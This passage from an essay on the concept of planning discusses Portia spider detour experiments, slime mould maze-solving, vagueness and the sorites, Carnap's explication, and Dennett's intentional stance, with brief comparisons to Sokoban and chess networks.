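In a later experiment, *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson (2019) tested whether Portia takes a detour only when it has to. They gave young spiders, 4 mm long, a winding walkway of about 32 cm. In some trials, a causeway also ran straight across the water. With the causeway in place, 49 of 60 spiders headed for it and 11 for the walkway. Without it, 38 of 60 went to the walkway and the other 22 went to where the causeway would have been. None of the 49 spiders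 that had seen pieces of leaf instead of prey took the walkway.

These figures include only spiders that spent at least four minutes looking at the important parts of the apparatus and then went more or less directly to one of the routes. Of the 38 spiders that chose the walkway when it was the only dry way across, only 12 reached the other end within 45 minutes without turning back.

### Following a rail with the eyes

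The spiders certainly used something they had seen from the tower, but they may not have needed to remember a route. *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* (Hill, 1979) had proposed that a jumping spider remembers where its prey is and heads for a visible object, such as part of a plant, that may give it access to the prey. If the spider only picks an object that brings it closer to the prey, Hill's proposal can't explain why Portia walked to poles on the opposite side of the platform from the lure.

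A rule about where to look does better. Suppose a spider looks at the prey, then follows the nearest rail with its eyes. If it comes to a gap, it looks back at the prey and tries again. When its gaze reaches a pole that stands on the ground, it walks to that pole. This rule requires the spider to remember only one pole, and it leads to the right pole in all 12 of Tarsitano and Jackson's arrangements, including those where the right pole is further away or on the far side of the wrong one.

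Tarsitano and Jackson sorted the routes into types, such as clockwise and anticlockwise, and found no simple rule based on type that explained how often the spiders chose a route. But this doesn't rule out following a rail, which would work equally well on every type, and they suggested studying how the spiders scan. Cross and Jackson think the evidence of planning in Portia's other behaviour counts against simple rules. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) also gives a reason not to assume the simplest explanation from the start: Portia hunts many kinds of spider, and jumping spiders have large brains for arachnids. That is a reason to take planning seriously before seeing the results, but it doesn't make the results any less probable if the spiders follow rails.

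There is some evidence that the spiders remember more than a pole. Nearly half of the spiders that chose the wrong route gave up at the top of its first pole, almost five times as many as gave up at any other point. Spiders on the right route gave up at a steady rate along the way. Neither group could see the lure from the top of the first pole, so the spiders on the wrong route may have noticed that the route didn't match what they remembered. But a spider that never saw the route clearly would be more likely both to choose wrongly and to give up early, whatever it remembered.

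Portia also remembers its prey. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds, and spiders were less likely to attack if its species or colour had changed when the shutter opened. In another experiment, spiders were less likely to finish a detour if one prey had become two or two had become three, even up to 21 minutes later. Changing three to four or six made no detectable difference. A spider on a detour may therefore have a representation of the outcome, which is enough for a plan in the sense used here.

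It is less clear whether the spider evaluates its options. If its eyes follow a rail from the prey to a pole, it has in a way worked out where the pole leads. The Sokoban network does something similar when it extends a route backwards from a target. But the spider may walk to the last thing it looked at without predicting that this will take it to the prey. Even if we knew every movement of its eyes, we might not know whether to call this an evaluation.

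### A slime mould that fills the maze

Physarum polycephalum is a slime mould, a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons. *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (Nakagaki et al., 2000) reported that it can find the shortest path between two points in a labyrinth. According to the procedure quoted by Science Buddies, the researchers put small pieces of the mould throughout a maze, where they spread and merged into one organism that filled all the corridors. The researchers then put food at two points, with four possible routes between them.

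The mould shrank from the dead ends, and eventually a single tube remained along the shortest route, as *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) describes. Fluid flows back and forth through the tubes. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* (2023) explains that the mould withdraws from areas where it has found no food and widens the tubes that carry nutrients. A simplified calculation shows how this can select the shorter of two routes:

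flow ∝ width ÷ length

new width ∝ flow

Suppose two tubes connect the food, one 10 cm long and the other 20 cm, and they start equally wide. The short tube has twice the flow, so it becomes twice as wide as the long one. It then has four times the flow, then eight times, and by the tenth round 1,024 times. No part of the mould needs information about either tube's length.

Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, compare filling the maze to giving a robot a map. The comparison is fair in that the mould's body has the same layout as the corridors, but the mould is already in every corridor when it begins to choose. It compares the routes by what is flowing through them and never represents a route it has not yet taken.

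Reid and colleagues then studied the mould in places it had not filled. The mould leaves a trail of slime as it crawls. In a maze with one fork, 39 of 40 moulds chose a clean arm over one already covered in slime. When both arms had slime, the moulds showed no preference.

The researchers tested whether this helps the mould find its way by putting sugar behind a U-shaped barrier. The sugar spread through the jelly underneath and drew the mould into the trap. On clean jelly, 96% of 24 moulds got out and reached the sugar within five days. When slime already covered the jelly, so that a mould could not detect its own trail, only 33% of another 24 did. Without the barrier, the slime coating made no significant difference, so it had not stopped the moulds from sensing the sugar.

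The slime trail works as a memory outside the body. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023) describes a second memory inside the body, where tubes near food grow thicker and so preserve information about where the food was. Both record what has already happened. A mould can get out of the trap by following a heuristic, moving towards sugar and away from slime, without representing the way out.

### Two ways for a word to be unclear

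Two people might disagree about whether the slime mould plans because they use "plan" in different senses. The mould doesn't plan in the sense used here, because it predicts nothing. But someone who uses the word for anything that controls the order of a series of operations, as Miller and colleagues did, might find a plan in the way the mould grows and then withdraws. Once the two people say which of the four senses they mean, they should be able to agree.

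Choosing one sense of "planning" helps less with the spider. People who agree that planning requires an agent to evaluate its options by their predicted consequences may still disagree about whether following a rail counts. The word is vague, which means it has no sharp boundary even within one sense. "Tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring them more accurately doesn't settle the question.

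### Cutting a search one move at a time

Philosophers study vagueness with an ancient puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing every grain, one at a time, also leaves a heap.

The same argument works for planning. Suppose a chess program examines every line of play 20 moves ahead and picks the best. It clearly plans. Now limit it to 19 moves. It would be strange to say that this program plans but that the new one doesn't, and the same seems true of each further cut:

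a program that searches 20 moves ahead plans

if a program that searches *n* moves ahead plans, so does one that searches *n* − 1

therefore, a program that searches 0 moves ahead plans

The conclusion is false, because the last program predicts nothing and chooses its move by some feature of the current position. But the argument is valid, so at least one premise must be false, and it is hard to believe that a single move makes the difference between planning and not planning.

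The definition used here does draw a line between a program that looks one move ahead and a program that looks no moves ahead. Only the first compares its moves by what they lead to, as the rat did when it turned right, having eaten its meal of cheese. Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions, which might put the line between two moves and one.

But the vagueness returns if we make the one-move program's prediction cruder. At first it predicts all 64 squares of the board after each move and judges the result. We then remove one square at a time from the prediction and replace it with a score the move has earned in past games. With one square left, the program still predicts something, but its choice depends almost entirely on past reward, and with none left it is model-free. The definition doesn't specify how much of a choice has to depend on prediction.

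### What to do about a missing edge

Researchers could set a threshold, as the law does for adulthood, and agree, for instance, that planning starts at three moves ahead. This would make their counts consistent, but looking three moves ahead is not importantly different from looking two ahead, and a move in one task may not correspond to a move in another. Tarsitano and Jackson's routes had six straight segments. A spider that remembers all six might be looking six moves ahead, while one that remembers only a pole is looking one move ahead. Researchers would therefore need to find out what the spider remembers before they could apply the threshold.

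Cross and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's division of creatures into four kinds. Darwinian creatures rely on inborn solutions, Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error, Popperian creatures work out a solution before acting, and Gregorian creatures also use mental tools such as language. Cross and colleagues regard cognition as a continuum, but also say that Popperian creatures, because they rely on representations, have crossed a threshold into genuine cognition. The two claims are compatible, since water warms gradually and still boils at a definite temperature. But it isn't obvious that an animal changes as abruptly as boiling water when it comes to rely more on representations.

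Another response is to treat planning as a matter of degree. An agent can plan further ahead, compare more options, cope with more unfamiliar situations or revise its plans more readily. The agents described so far have very different profiles:

| Agent | Distance ahead | Options compared | New situations | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portia | from one pole to a whole route | possibly two routes | chose well on its only trial | may give up on a wrong route |
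| Slime mould | none | four routes, by growing along them | coped with an unfamiliar trap | withdraws from dead ends |
| Sokoban network | box moves up to 50 steps away | little sign of any comparison | solved most new levels | often changed routes when a wall appeared |
| Leela | some information about the seventh move | every legal move | solved many selected puzzles | changes its preferred move between layers |

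The table is more informative than a yes or no, but it doesn't put the agents in a single order. The Sokoban network represents actions further ahead than Leela does, while Leela compares more options. Ranking them would require deciding how much each dimension counts, which the experiments can't determine. The slime mould also does well in three columns without predicting anything. A scale of planning therefore needs a minimum requirement, such as using predicted consequences at all, but that requirement is also vague.

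The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing a vague word with a precise one made for a particular purpose, a method he called explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place, as well as exact, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as possible. Physicists replaced "warm" with temperature. Carnap also noted that zoologists' replacement for "fish" leaves out whales. The new concept loses part of the ordinary meaning but supports more general statements.

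Several such concepts could replace "planning". A neuroscientist might ask whether an animal passes both of the cheese maze tests, and a researcher studying chess networks might ask whether information about the third move affects the first. The groups that tested language models on couplets already work this way, which is why one model can pass one test and fail another without contradiction.

P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a word doesn't answer the questions people asked using the old one. Someone who wonders whether spiders plan may not care whether spiders pass a test that a laboratory has named "planning". This objection is good if the person has a further question in mind, such as whether the spider imagines reaching its prey, but then they can ask that question directly. If they can't say what else they want to know, the old word probably wasn't helping them.

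Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't locate. On his view, one cut in the chess program's search ends the planning, so the second premise of the argument is false for one value of *n*. We can't know which one because the boundary depends on how people use the word, and a very slight difference in use would have moved it without changing our judgements. This solves the puzzle without changing the rules of logic, but many philosophers find it implausible that our careless use of a word could fix so exact a boundary. Even if Williamson is right, no experiment could find the boundary, so researchers would still need some other way to decide what to test.

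Explication seems the most useful of these responses for research, and the dimensions in the table are a good basis for it. But it works only when people know what they want to distinguish, and two further disputes are partly about what to distinguish.

### Whether a planner must represent time

In *Thinking in and about time* (2019), the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack argue that animals may have no concept of past or future. They distinguish two systems. A temporal updating system maintains a model of how the world is now and changes it when new information arrives. A temporal reasoning system can also represent how things were or will be, and in what order events happen. They think people have both systems, while other animals and human infants have only the first.

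If a dog sees someone carry a ball from the kitchen to the garden, its model changes from "ball in the kitchen" to "ball in the garden". The dog doesn't have to represent that the ball used to be somewhere else. A system that updates its model in this way can also respond to the passage of time without representing it. A jay might stop looking for worms that have had time to rot because some internal timer has removed "good worms here" from its model, just as an egg timer rings after four minutes without representing that it was set four minutes ago.

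Portia fits this account easily. As it climbs down from the tower, its model of the world could contain the prey in one place and a pole in another, both as they are now. If Hoerl and McCormack are right, neither the spider nor any jay, ape or raven has episodic foresight.

The spider could still plan in the sense used here. A rat at a junction can represent that turning right leads to water without representing when it will reach the water. Some might reply that consequences come after actions, so anything that predicts consequences represents time at least minimally. Whether representing only that an action leads to an outcome counts as representing the future is another borderline question.

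Some published replies dispute the facts. Gerardo Viera and Eric Margolis argue that animals perceive the order of events, for example whether a sound came before or after a flash, so they must represent some relations in time. Hoerl and McCormack can answer that perceiving one event after another differs from thinking about the order of past events. Angelica Kaufmann and Arnon Cahen point to wild male orangutans, whose long calls indicate which way they will travel, even the next day. This looks more like a plan for tomorrow, but an orangutan already inclined to go north might call northwards in the evening and still be so inclined in the morning, without having thought about the morning.

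The two sides of the dispute make different predictions. An animal that only updates its model should keep whatever it learned last, so it should make mistakes when it learns about the later of two events first, unless some present clue, such as a fresher scent, shows which is more recent. An animal that can reason about time should be able to put the events in order.

### Predictable as a planner

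Dennett holds that we can often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, which he calls taking the intentional stance. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants. If this predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough varied situations, Dennett thinks there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and wants. On this view, something plans if and only if we can predict its behaviour that well by treating it as a planner.

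*Extended spider cognition* (Japyassú and Laland, 2017) says that spiders "behave as if planning routes in advance". On Dennett's view, the words "as if" add nothing once the pattern is reliable enough. If we suppose that Portia wants the prey and believes that the left pole leads to it, we can predict its choice correctly 94% of the time in the test with two walkways.

Dennett's intentional stance works less well for predicting what the slime mould does. An agent that wanted the sugar and could work out a way round the barrier should escape the trap whether or not there was slime on the ground. We could make the prediction fit by supposing that the mould on coated jelly wrongly believed it had already been everywhere. But the rule "moves towards sugar and away from slime" gives the same prediction with less effort, and Dennett values the intentional stance for the effort it saves. So his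 view doesn't commit him to saying that the mould plans.

Realists about representation require more. They think an agent plans only if it has inner states that stand for possible actions or outcomes, and if those states cause its behaviour because of what they stand for. Their best example is Block's lookup table, whose behaviour could be predicted by treating it as an intelligent speaker, even though it has no such states. Dennett usually answers that no such table could exist, and that anything real that behaves flexibly enough must have inner machinery that plays much the same role as beliefs and plans, even if no single part of it corresponds to a particular belief.

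The two views mostly lead to the same experiments. If a spider follows rails with its eyes, it should fail in some situation where a planner would succeed, perhaps when two rails cross and its eyes can easily move from one to the other. A realist would count the failure as evidence about the process inside the spider, while Dennett would count it as a limit on how well we can predict the spider by treating it as a planner. They disagree only if the rule and the planner would make the same choice in every situation the spider could meet. Dennett would then say there is nothing more to find out about whether it plans, while the realist would still want to know which process it used.

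Cross and colleagues apply Dennett's term "Popperian creature" to Portia, but for a realist's reason, that the spider relies on internal representations. That reason depends on evidence about what the spider remembers.

### If everyone used the word in the same way

Existing experiments don't show whether Portia remembers a route and expects it to lead to prey, or remembers only a pole. Researchers would therefore still disagree about whether the spider plans, even if they agreed that the first counts as planning and the second doesn't.

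Researchers could test this by replacing the ramp at the top while a spider walks from the tower to the correct pole. The new ramp would turn the other way but still lead to the prey. Other spiders, chosen at random, would get an identical replacement ramp. If the spiders that gave up on the wrong pole in 1997 did so because the route didn't match their memory, perhaps half of the spiders with a changed ramp should also give up. If those earlier spiders simply had a poor view of the route, changing the ramp should make little difference.

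Agreeing on what the word means would also not explain why the 22 spiders walked to the edge of the water when there was no causeway. They may not have noticed that it was missing, or they may have noticed and been drawn towards the prey anyway. Their eye movements on the tower might help to show which, since a spider that never looked at the gap couldn't have taken it into account.

There would be much less left to argue about with the slime mould. Biologists could still ask what makes some tubes thicken and others shrink. Two proposed causes are interacting rhythms in the cell and a substance released near food that softens the tube walls. Neither would let the mould predict where a tube leads.
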